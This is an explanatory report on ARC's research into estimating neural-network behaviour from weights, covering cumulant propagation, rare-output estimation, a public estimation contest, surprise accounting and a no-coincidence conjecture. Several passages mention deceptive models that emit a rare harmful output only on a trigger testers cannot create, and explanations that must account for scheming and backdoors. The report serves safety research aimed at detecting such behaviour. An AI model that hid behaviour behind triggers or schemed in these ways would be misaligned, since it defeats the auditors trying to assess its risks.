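The right-hand side of the error condition is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² samples. Sampling therefore meets the runtime and error conditions, so the principle would be trivially true without the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic. That requirement is the only one without a formal definition. ARC keeps the requirement because it expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

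The principle doesn't guarantee that heuristic estimates will beat sampling, because some facts about a network have no pattern to exploit. Suppose only the first 10 of a circuit's 100 input bits matter, and its outputs on the 1,024 combinations of those bits look like coin flips. If G can run the circuit only 512 times, it should check 512 different combinations and count the rest as half 1s and half 0s. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. π can't improve on this modest gain because the outputs have no further pattern to explain.

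### Products of random functions

ARC began with problems whose parameters are random, so that no explanation is necessary. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes several that share the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x)

One is a counting version of the logic puzzles used to show that verification is NP-complete. Each F is a clause such as "a or b or c", equal to 1 if true and 0 if false, and x is a random assignment of true or false to every variable. The average of the product is the fraction of assignments that solve the puzzle. A random clause with three variables is true 7/8 of the time, so for 20 clauses the presumption of independence gives an estimate of (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. The true fraction varies from puzzle to puzzle because clauses share variables, as the two clauses of the three-bit circuit shared x2.

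ARC's estimator multiplies clauses into a running product one at a time. Each multiplication makes the product more complicated, so the estimator then simplifies it, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. It selects this information using the known distribution of the remaining clauses.

The same approach estimates how much of space lies on the chosen side of all k random planes, using polynomials of limited degree to describe the running product. On both problems, it matches or beats sampling up to logarithmic factors. It does less well on the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. The permanent is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs.

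### How cumulant propagation works

Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate weighted sums with a function such as ReLU, are closer to the networks people use. Wu and colleagues study MLPs before training, when their weights are random. Their estimator uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, without running the network.

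Their method, cumulant propagation, extends covariance propagation to relations among more than two neurons. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures how three variables are related beyond what their means and covariances capture. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and Z = XY. Each pair has covariance 0, so covariance propagation would treat the three variables as unrelated. But XYZ is always 1, and their third-order cumulant is also 1.

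For a bell curve, all cumulants above second order are 0. The estimator starts with the input's cumulants and works through the network, alternating between two steps.

**The matrix step** is exact. If each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values h, with weights W, then

κ(z_i, z_j, z_k) = Σ W_ia W_jb W_kc κ(h_a, h_b, h_c)

where κ denotes a cumulant and the sum runs over all choices of a, b and c. The same rule with two indices gives the covariance formula AΣAᵀ.

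**The activation step** is harder because ReLU bends the distribution. The estimator writes ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. These are uncorrelated with one another when t follows a standard bell curve, which makes the cumulants of the result much easier to calculate. If two neurons have standard bell-curve inputs with correlation r, for example, their covariance after ReLU is

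r/4 + r²/(4π) + smaller terms

In a random network of width n, two neurons typically have a correlation r of around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. The r² term then adds about 2% to the first term, and the estimator can safely drop the rest.

This shortcut fails when a neuron appears twice in the same cumulant, as in its own variance, because r is then 1. The two terms above sum to 0.330, but the true variance is 0.341, and making the network wider doesn't shrink the gap. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these cumulants from powers of ReLU. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

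The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. At width n = 256, the covariance table has 65,536 entries, the third-order table has about 17 million, and the fourth-order table has over 4 billion. The estimator therefore tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and drops nearly everything above it. For wide networks, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so a higher K gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. When K is 3 or more, storing the largest table compactly saves a further factor of n.

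### Results on random networks

To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling needs 1/ε² runs, and each run takes about n² operations per layer. Its total time is therefore proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about their method for a fixed number of layers as the width grows:

- The basic version achieves the same error in time O(n²/ε²), which matches sampling.
- If the target ε² is at most about 1/n², the version with compact storage needs only O(n/ε²), which is faster by a factor of n.

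The proofs assume that each layer's activation function is a polynomial. ReLU isn't one, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments. Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion runs of each network.

In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the heuristic method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a factor of 1,000. With eight hidden layers, the method fell behind sampling once K reached 4.

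Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the squared error divided by the variance of the output is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. If so, going from four layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this bound by 512 when K is 3. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required accuracy is very high.

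These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC reports that the method often runs slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized the code for real hardware.

### Estimating rare outputs

Sampling is least accurate for rare outputs, which is where accuracy matters most to the safety case. If an output has probability p and we take N samples, the typical relative error is about 1/√(pN). When p is 100 times smaller than 1/N, that error is 1,000%, while guessing zero gives an error of only 100%.

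In 2024, Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often language models with one to four layers would predict a particular unlikely token (a word or part of a word) on random inputs from a specified distribution. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then gives them less weight to correct for oversampling them. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the rare token's probability. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did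 best. However, importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output, which may be impossible if a deceptive model produces it only in response to a signal that testers can't create.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops another method, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one input in ten reaches the first level of a score, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on for nine levels, the probability of reaching the last level is one in a billion, although no single stage is rare. The paper also proposes a new way to score estimates, because an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate wastes auditors' time.

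In their 2026 experiments, Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events by replacing the last ReLU in a random MLP with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. With K set to 3, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30% for events with probabilities of around two in a million, which are 100 times too rare for that many samples to measure. It outperformed all the alternatives they tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times too rare. Unlike importance sampling, it didn't need to find any inputs that triggered the event.

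This is the strongest evidence so far that reasoning from a network's weights can measure risks that testing would miss. But the networks had random weights, and the event was just a large output.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to improve on these results between late May and October 2026. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But contestants could use any method and any amount of help from language models.

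An entry was a program that read a random MLP's weights and estimated the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets out the scoring, in which lower is better:

score = mean squared error × max(0.5, fraction of the computing budget used)

Plain sampling gets about the same score whether it uses half the budget or all of it, because halving the number of samples doubles the squared error. Using less than half the budget earns no further reward, which put estimators that needed far less at a disadvantage.

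The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers of 256 neurons, four times as many layers as in the warm-up round, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

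The forum user jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, used a language model to help summarize the entries whose creators had published their methods. These are some of their scores on the public leaderboard, with a typical score for plain sampling:

| Entry | Main method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi | Evenly spread sample points, with an analytic correction | 0.91 |
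| kaileh57 | Evenly spread sample points | 0.97 |
| ely2sh | Evenly spread sample points | 1.08 |
| nitiz_khanal | Random sampling with adjustments and computational shortcuts | 1.73 |
| Typical plain sampling | Independent random inputs | about 6.5 |
| Team Puffi's second estimator | Cumulant propagation with a new approximation | 16.5 |

The top three entries in the table gained much of their advantage by choosing where to sample. In these networks, doubling an input doubles every output, so only the input's direction needs sampling. The entries took their directions from a mathematical construction called a Kerdock set. In 256 dimensions, the full set has 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular lines, and any two lines from different groups meet at the same angle. Counting both directions along each line gives 66,048 sample points, which are spread much more evenly than random ones.

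Using the standard approximation for very wide random networks, kaileh57 proved that no other fixed set of that many positively weighted points could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.023%.

The leading entries also analyzed the weights, but mostly to reduce the computation each run needed. For example, many skipped neurons that stayed at 0 throughout a short trial. Team Puffi also calculated the average values at the ninth layer analytically. The difference between these and the sampled values showed roughly how unrepresentative the sample was, and the team used it to correct the final answer. This cut the squared error by about 18%.

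Team Puffi's mechanistic estimator scored far worse than plain sampling, but the score does not account for how little computation it used. It took about 0.5 billion operations per network, about as many as 120 runs of the network. On the census's figures, plain sampling with 120 runs would have a squared error about 100 times larger than the estimator's. But the estimator could not match sampling with 65,000 runs, and tracking more cumulants was a poor way to close the gap. In the team's tests, standard cumulant propagation with K = 4 had about twice the estimator's squared error and used about 200 times as much computation.

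These scores are provisional. Prizes depend on a re-run on networks that contestants have not seen, and AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 opened. The published methods are also a skewed sample. In the forum post *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own, nearly all undocumented. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, another contestant noticed an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggests that it treated the public ones specially. AIcrowd later removed the two best scores from the public leaderboard, and the census found no published technique that could explain them.

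For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The new networks had the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had beaten sampling. The budget was again enough for about 65,000 runs. AIcrowd also required every calculation to go through its operation counter. In Phase 1, contestants could run outside code, and each second it ran counted against their budget.

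An early Phase 2 entry relied much more on analyzing the networks' weights. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimator that combines three-quarters of a covariance propagation estimate with one-quarter of a sampling estimate. It beat its baseline by about 25% on the public networks while using 9% of the budget. This suggests that the two methods make different errors, so combining them can help even when neither is clearly better, though one entry isn't enough to tell which approach won the phase.

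ARC also offered a prize in each phase for the best algorithmic idea. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in ones that rely heavily on sampling. A method can win on accuracy by using well-chosen sample points without showing much about how a network works.

### Beating sampling without understanding

ARC had hoped that accuracy alone could identify mechanistic methods. The test would add up an estimator's squared error over increasing budgets. For sampling, this error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the total finite, which requires beating sampling by a roughly logarithmic factor. If this were true, AI systems might have been able to find mechanistic estimators by searching for that property,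 without a definition of "mechanistic".

The conjecture is very likely false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version, which they verified in Lean. The total is finite for several problems, including random logic puzzles, but not for all. The criterion is also too loose, because sampling at well-spread points often beats random sampling by enough to meet it, and Hilton and colleagues don't count such sampling as mechanistic.

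The matching sampling principle could still be true, because it only requires heuristic estimates to match the accuracy of sampling, not beat it. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only slight evidence against it. But ARC still has no simple formal test for the one condition that distinguishes the principle from ordinary sampling. The attempt took about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues now regard it as a strategic mistake, partly because they could have predicted that AI would probably solve such a well-defined problem soon.

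### Trained networks

All these accuracy results concern random weights. In a trained network, a few high-order relations can matter more than all the low-order ones, so an estimator that drops everything above order K may discard the relations that training created. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because its weights stopped being random as it learned.

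ARC made its first serious attempt at trained weights with an MLP that has one very wide hidden layer and in which only the output weights are trained. The network's output before the final activation function is close to a polynomial in its inputs. The explanation π contains the polynomial's coefficients, and G uses them to calculate the cumulants of the output as an infinite sum. If the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples G is compared against, π has enough room for the coefficients needed in this calculation. ARC also believed that it could learn these coefficients alongside training.

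By late 2025, ARC could approximate the infinite sum by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input. It was still looking for a faster method for less extreme cases and didn't know whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

Real data adds another difficulty, because nobody has a formula for the inputs that users send. ARC plans to learn about the inputs by sampling and to analyze only the network mechanistically. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, this can still beat plain sampling in simple cases. Suppose the network computes x², and x follows a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, but we don't know the mean. Averaging x² over T samples gives a squared error of about 6/T. Estimating the mean m from the same samples and calculating m² + 1 gives about 4/T. This improvement depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, and ARC has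 spent little time on harder cases.

The most direct test on fully trained networks is *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights that ARC released in January 2026. ARC has spent the most time on models that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The results get worse quickly as the models grow:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Model's accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
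|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-weight model's answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of several wedge-shaped regions the pair falls into. A perfect model would switch answers where x₀ = x₁. Near that line, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the model is wrong only in a thin sliver beside it. The sliver's angle implies an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

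The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every region is impractical for long lists. For the 32-weight model, ARC kept the work manageable by using approximate symmetries in the weights. To check that its estimate wasn't close by luck, ARC averaged the error over many copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, as Wu had done with the largest-number model.

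The 432-weight model has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out what several of them do. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent number. Others compute the maximum with a different number left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number changes the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the trained model's other neurons have many strong connections and don't correspond to neurons in the handmade model. ARC also had no way to account for its approximation errors, which grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons.

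ARC has issued a public challenge to estimate this model's accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than sampling would have using the same amount of computation. It would consider success on this model, or on most of the larger *AlgZoo* models, a major research breakthrough.

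## How to tell when an explanation has left nothing important out

ARC can tell that its explanation of the 432-weight model is incomplete, because sampling estimates the model's accuracy better than the explanation does. Nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophe too rare to sample. An estimate of one in a trillion could mean that the network is safe, or that the researchers missed the part that makes it dangerous. Anyone who relies on heuristic estimates therefore needs another way to judge whether an explanation leaves out anything important.

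### Counting surprise

ARC proposed a measure called surprise accounting. It asks how surprising a behavior remains once we have an explanation, and adds how surprising the explanation itself is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation

The surprise of an event and the surprise of an explanation are both measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have 10 bits. An explanation has one bit for each detail in it that had two equally likely possibilities.

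ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit with a top half and a bottom half. Each half combines the same eight inputs into a single value through seven AND and OR gates, and a final gate combines the two values. Some of the connections have NOT gates, which swap TRUE and FALSE. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have produced TRUE or FALSE, so the behavior carries 256 bits of surprise.

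We first notice that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND, which takes one bit to specify. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3) bits. Over 256 inputs, that makes 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.

The explanation next adds the NOT gates. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so describing this pattern takes 15 bits. Under this pattern, counterpart values start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. The explanation doesn't yet cover the AND and OR gates, so it treats them as random. Half the time two counterpart gates differ, which preserves the opposition, and half the time they match, which on average removes it. The correlation therefore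 halves at each of the three layers and reaches −1/8 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%, and the total barely changes, to 107.17 bits.

In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes seven more bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must therefore be TRUE, which leaves no surprise to account for.

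| Pattern noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A total that has stopped falling is weak evidence that nothing important is left to find. Noticing the NOT gates added 15 bits to the total and removed barely more than 15. Noticing only the eight pairs in the first layer would have raised the total to 115.25 bits, because unexplained NOT gates in later layers would remove the correlation. A search that made one observation at a time, and kept only those that lowered the total, would have stopped at 107.25 bits.

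The final explanation here is also a proof, but a good explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating its output as random. Running the actual circuit on all 256 inputs, by contrast, proves that it always outputs TRUE but doesn't explain why. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2022 that each step of such a proof seems to work out by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the behavior.

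### When to stop

ARC's stopping rule is to compare the total surprise, in bits, with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. We can measure optimization in bits too, by thinking of it as selection. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random circuits applies 10 bits of optimization.

The circuit's designer chose the gates in the top half at random, copied and negated that half to make the bottom one, and joined the two with an OR. The explanation's 23 bits correspond to the choices this procedure removed: 7 gates and 14 possible NOT gates in the bottom half, and two more choices where the halves meet. Under the rule, an explanation at 107 bits would still be missing about 84 bits of structure, and the search for more structure can stop at 23 bits.

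This works because the designer knew the recipe. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a trained network, and ARC's post doesn't explain how to convert a training run into bits. The size of the weights gives an upper limit. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights can reflect at most 16 trillion bits of selection, but training may use far fewer. Even an estimate accurate to 0.1% could be off by 16 billion bits, far more than it might take to describe a dangerous hidden behavior.

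ARC proposes building the explanation while the network trains. Gradient descent would adjust the explanation's free parameters to minimize total surprise, so that it could account for each piece of structure as training added it, including any backdoors. Wu and colleagues still thought in 2026 that explaining a trained network, or one chosen by an adversary, would probably require access to the training trajectory or the selection process. If so, an auditor who receives only the finished weights can't apply the stopping rule.

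The bit counts also depend on what else the circuit could have been. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit if the only alternative is AND, but four bits if we allow all 16 possible gates with two inputs. The example in ARC's post allows only AND and OR, and the post gives no general rule for choosing the alternatives.

The total measures surprise about only one chosen behavior, so an explanation of why a language model predicts text well could have a low total and still omit a rare behavior that hardly affects its predictions. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one defender of the plan pointed out that training already settles which facts a model memorizes and which it derives, and hoped that a similar loss function could settle what an explanation takes for granted. A skeptic replied that the explanation's task is harder than the model's, because it has to cover scheming, which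 doesn't help the model's performance, without covering everything else that doesn't help either.

### Selective argument

An explanation can also mislead by including a one-sided selection of true observations. When the estimator G was given only the 1s from a list of 500 1s and 500 −1s, it estimated the list's sum as 500, but the correct sum is 0.

Unlike a heuristic estimate, a proven bound stays true when facts are left out, though it may be looser than it needs to be. If we know only that each of the 1,000 terms is 1 or −1, we can prove that the total lies between −1,000 and 1,000. Proving that 500 of them are 1s narrows the range to between 0 and 1,000. This range is lopsided because the proof leaves out the −1s, but it still contains the true total. A regulator can therefore accept a valid proof without asking why its author chose those particular facts.

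Showing a heuristic estimator G only selected terms of a sum can bias its estimate, and the possible error grows with the number of terms. A sum of a million random 1s and −1s is typically within about 1,000 of zero, but showing G only the 1s would push its estimate to about 500,000.

Having two people argue for opposite conclusions doesn't always fix the problem. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 are 2s and 200 are −1s, so the total is 0. If each side reveals one term per turn, then after 100 turns each they have revealed 100 2s and 100 −1s, and G's estimate is 100. The side arguing for a high total wins because each 2 changes the estimate more than each −1 does. In a finite sum, the other side can eventually catch up by revealing the remaining −1s, but Christiano and colleagues describe infinite sums in which it never does.

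Proving bounds on a quantity doesn't solve the problem either. The 2022 paper constructs a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, based on an infinite sum of terms with random signs. Someone can move G's estimate to almost exactly −1 by revealing enough negative terms. An opponent can then move it to almost exactly 1 by revealing enough positive terms, and the two can continue like this forever.

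To correct for selection, G would have to account for how someone chose the arguments. If G were told that a person had looked for the argument that would raise its estimate the most, it could use their failure to find a stronger one as evidence. But Christiano and colleagues define G to use only the arguments themselves and make no assumptions about where they came from, which could be a careless search or an untrusted party.

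Surprise accounting helps a little. It counts every computation in an argument toward the total surprise, so a list of 500 separate terms adds a lot, while a short observation such as "the signs alternate" adds little. A search for low total surprise would favor the short observation. However, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, this only improves the arguments that researchers find. The one-sided list would still skew G's estimate if someone supplied it.

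### Unpredictable errors

Anyone who knows that G was given only the 1s can predict that its estimate is too high. The 2024 paper starts from the idea that G itself should never be able to predict this kind of error in its own estimates. ARC compares this to the Bayesian rule that people who expect to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today.

The first version of the principle concerns revisions. Let Π be a set of arguments about a quantity Y, and let Π′ contain some of them. Then

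G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The left side is G's prediction, using only Π′, of what it will estimate once it has all of Π. The paper calls this property iterated estimation. When G was estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of 20 square roots, the proof about √101 brought its estimate to 90.5. G should then predict that its estimate after the next proof will also be 90.5, although that proof brings it to 90.

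The second version, error orthogonality, concerns errors. For any other quantity X, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ drawn from Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

Here Y − G(Y | Π) is G's error. The formula requires that G's estimates of other quantities don't help it predict that error.

This also rules out an estimator that revises its estimate twice as much as it should when given a digit. If the first digit is 9, the estimate should rise from 90 to 94.5, but it rises to 99. If the digit is 0, the estimate falls to 81 instead of 85.5. The excess revisions cancel on average, so the estimator can't be used to predict its next revision. But its errors follow a pattern, because the estimate is too high whenever the digit is high. If X is the digit, Π and Π₁ contain the proof about it, and Π₂ is empty, the left side of the second formula is −8.25 instead of 0.

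Both formulas apply G to its own output, which makes them awkward to use. G could pass by treating such cases specially. Even the simplest equation the formulas yield also contains G's entire program, so it doesn't help someone who is still trying to write that program.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing G's opinion of itself with an average over many problems. G is "accurate" with respect to a predictor X if

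E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X] = 0

where the average runs over a chosen distribution of quantities Y. If X is always 1, G's errors must average out to zero. If X is the estimate that one argument suggests, adding any multiple of X to G's answer must not improve it on average. An estimator that met this condition for every argument it received would have left nothing in them unused, at least nothing that a simple linear correction could recover.

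### Two barriers

The first test problem is to estimate the average product of several related variables, each of which follows a bell curve with mean 0. For four variables there is an exact formula:

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃)

The sum has one term for each way of sorting the variables into pairs. With 20 variables, it has about 655 million terms, so an argument can usually include only some of them, and G has to combine the partial sums from different arguments.

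The way G should combine two arguments depends on how much they overlap. Suppose each argument covers 100 terms. If they have no terms in common, G should add the two partial sums. If they cover the same 100 terms, G should give each sum half weight. If they share 50 terms, the best weight for each sum is two-thirds for the random covariances in the paper.

The paper proves that calculating the overlap can be at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. The proof builds one argument whose terms represent every way of setting the puzzle's variables and another whose terms represent every way of satisfying its clauses, so the terms they share represent the solutions. No fast general method can therefore find the exact weights unless there is also a fast way to count such solutions. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that more complicated ways of combining the arguments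 won't work either. They found a way to estimate the overlap by sampling, but it can take exponentially long when two arguments are nearly identical.

The second problem is the permanent of a matrix, the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The presumption of independence suggests three estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. Linear regression can combine them accurately for matrices of random numbers from a bell curve. But the combined estimate can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries, and such a matrix can't have a negative permanent. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the permanent and the row and column estimates are all 0, and the whole-matrix estimate is about 0.008. The regression gives the whole-matrix estimate a negative weight, so the combined estimate is about −0.002.

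A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides the product by the whole-matrix estimate. This gives 0 here and is never negative for such matrices, but it isn't accurate in the paper's sense, because accuracy concerns corrections that G could add and this method corrects by multiplying.

Christiano and colleagues considered perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy to be that someone has to choose the distribution of problems, and the choice seems arbitrary. They rejected accuracy as a definition but kept the principle behind it, without finding a formal version that satisfied them. G's other coherence conditions don't make up for the missing formal version. For Boolean circuits, one known method satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs, yet uninformative arguments still change its estimates.

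### Checking against sampling

Since ARC adopted sampling as its benchmark, its work has mostly avoided this problem. ARC credits the change with the discoveries that made cumulant propagation accurate on wide random networks. The benchmark also helps detect omissions in practice, because if the estimator G does worse than sampling with the same computation, either the explanation π has left something out or G isn't using it well. The matching sampling principle limits the length of π, which is a cruder way of penalizing an explanation than counting its surprise.

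Comparing estimates with sampled outputs can't detect an omission that affects only outputs too rare to sample. Researchers would have to assume that an estimator that succeeds on behavior they can measure also succeeds on behavior they can't. ARC wants to avoid this kind of inference from past successes when it estimates what a network will do.

ARC has also narrowed what it expects a complete explanation to do. According to the 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, π should be enough for G to answer typical questions about the network, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. Asking how often a catastrophe detector returns 1 requires describing the detector, which may itself be a large neural network. An explanation that covered everything in the model could therefore still be incomplete for estimating the risk if it didn't also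 explain the detector.

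## Whether every surprising behavior has a short explanation

When a heuristic estimate differs from what a network does, ARC assumes that some explanation, short enough for a computer to use, would correct the estimate. If some surprising behavior has no such explanation, estimates of it could stay wrong however long people searched for one. ARC has tried to state this assumption as a precise conjecture, partly so that others could tell ARC if it is false.

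### Gowers's principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians are so confident about some statements they can't prove, such as that π is normal. As ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* explains, his answer is that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. If 11% of π's digits were 3s, there would have to be a reason for the excess. Nobody has seen any sign of one, so mathematicians expect 10%.

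The reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. As we count upward, the primes that leave 3 are usually more numerous, although we might expect an even split. Up to 100, for example, 13 primes leave 3 and only 11 leave 1. The heuristic reason for this pattern, called Chebyshev's bias, is that the even split applies to primes and their powers counted together. The square of every odd prime leaves 1, so the primes that leave 1 have to be slightly rarer to compensate.

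When ARC published its post in 2025, mathematicians could prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Alpöge's 2026 proof covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is part of what they assumed. The usual argument also makes its own assumption against coincidence, that certain numbers connected with the hypothesis have no unexpected relations to one another.

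Unlike induction, Gowers's principle doesn't predict that a pattern will continue. If 11% of the first million digits of π had been 3s, there would be a reason, but we would need to find it to know whether to expect an excess of 3s in later digits.

### ARC's conjecture

ARC's version is about reversible circuits. A gate is reversible if we can always work out its inputs from its outputs. A circuit made of such gates never turns two different inputs into the same output, so it just rearranges the possible strings of bits.

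Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. ARC defines P(C) as the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

Suppose n is 10, so the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each of these has a 2⁻¹⁰ chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 hits. The probability of none is

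(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵

Some circuits do satisfy P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. But this circuit's obvious structure explains why P holds.

For large n, we shouldn't expect any circuit of a given modest size to satisfy P by chance. ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, in which each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. At n = 10, there are enough such circuits that we should expect some to satisfy P by chance. But at n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and each has a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰ of satisfying P. So if a large circuit satisfies P, Gowers's principle suggests that it has some special structure.

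The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that someone can always point this structure out briefly. More precisely, it says that there is a verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an explanation π and runs in polynomial time, such that:

- for every C that satisfies P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC thinks π could probably be much shorter than this allows, roughly proportional to the circuit's size, as in the matching sampling principle.

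### Earlier versions

ARC first considered ordinary circuits that turn n bits into one bit, with the property of always outputting 1. This version had two flaws. First, V could ignore π, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it output 1 every time. Second, ordinary gates such as AND and OR lose information at each layer, so many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, and always outputting 1 would not be a coincidence.

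The next version used circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits, and the property was that a circuit never outputs all zeros. V could no longer rely on samples, because a circuit that behaves randomly outputs all zeros too rarely for a few tests to show it. But deep random circuits still tended to give the same output whatever the input, so ARC chose reversible circuits, which can't lose information.

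The choice of reversible gates matters too. A Toffoli gate flips one bit when two other bits are both 1. As a commenter pointed out, a circuit made only of Toffoli gates leaves a string of zeros unchanged, so it never satisfies P. V could then meet both conditions by rejecting every circuit.

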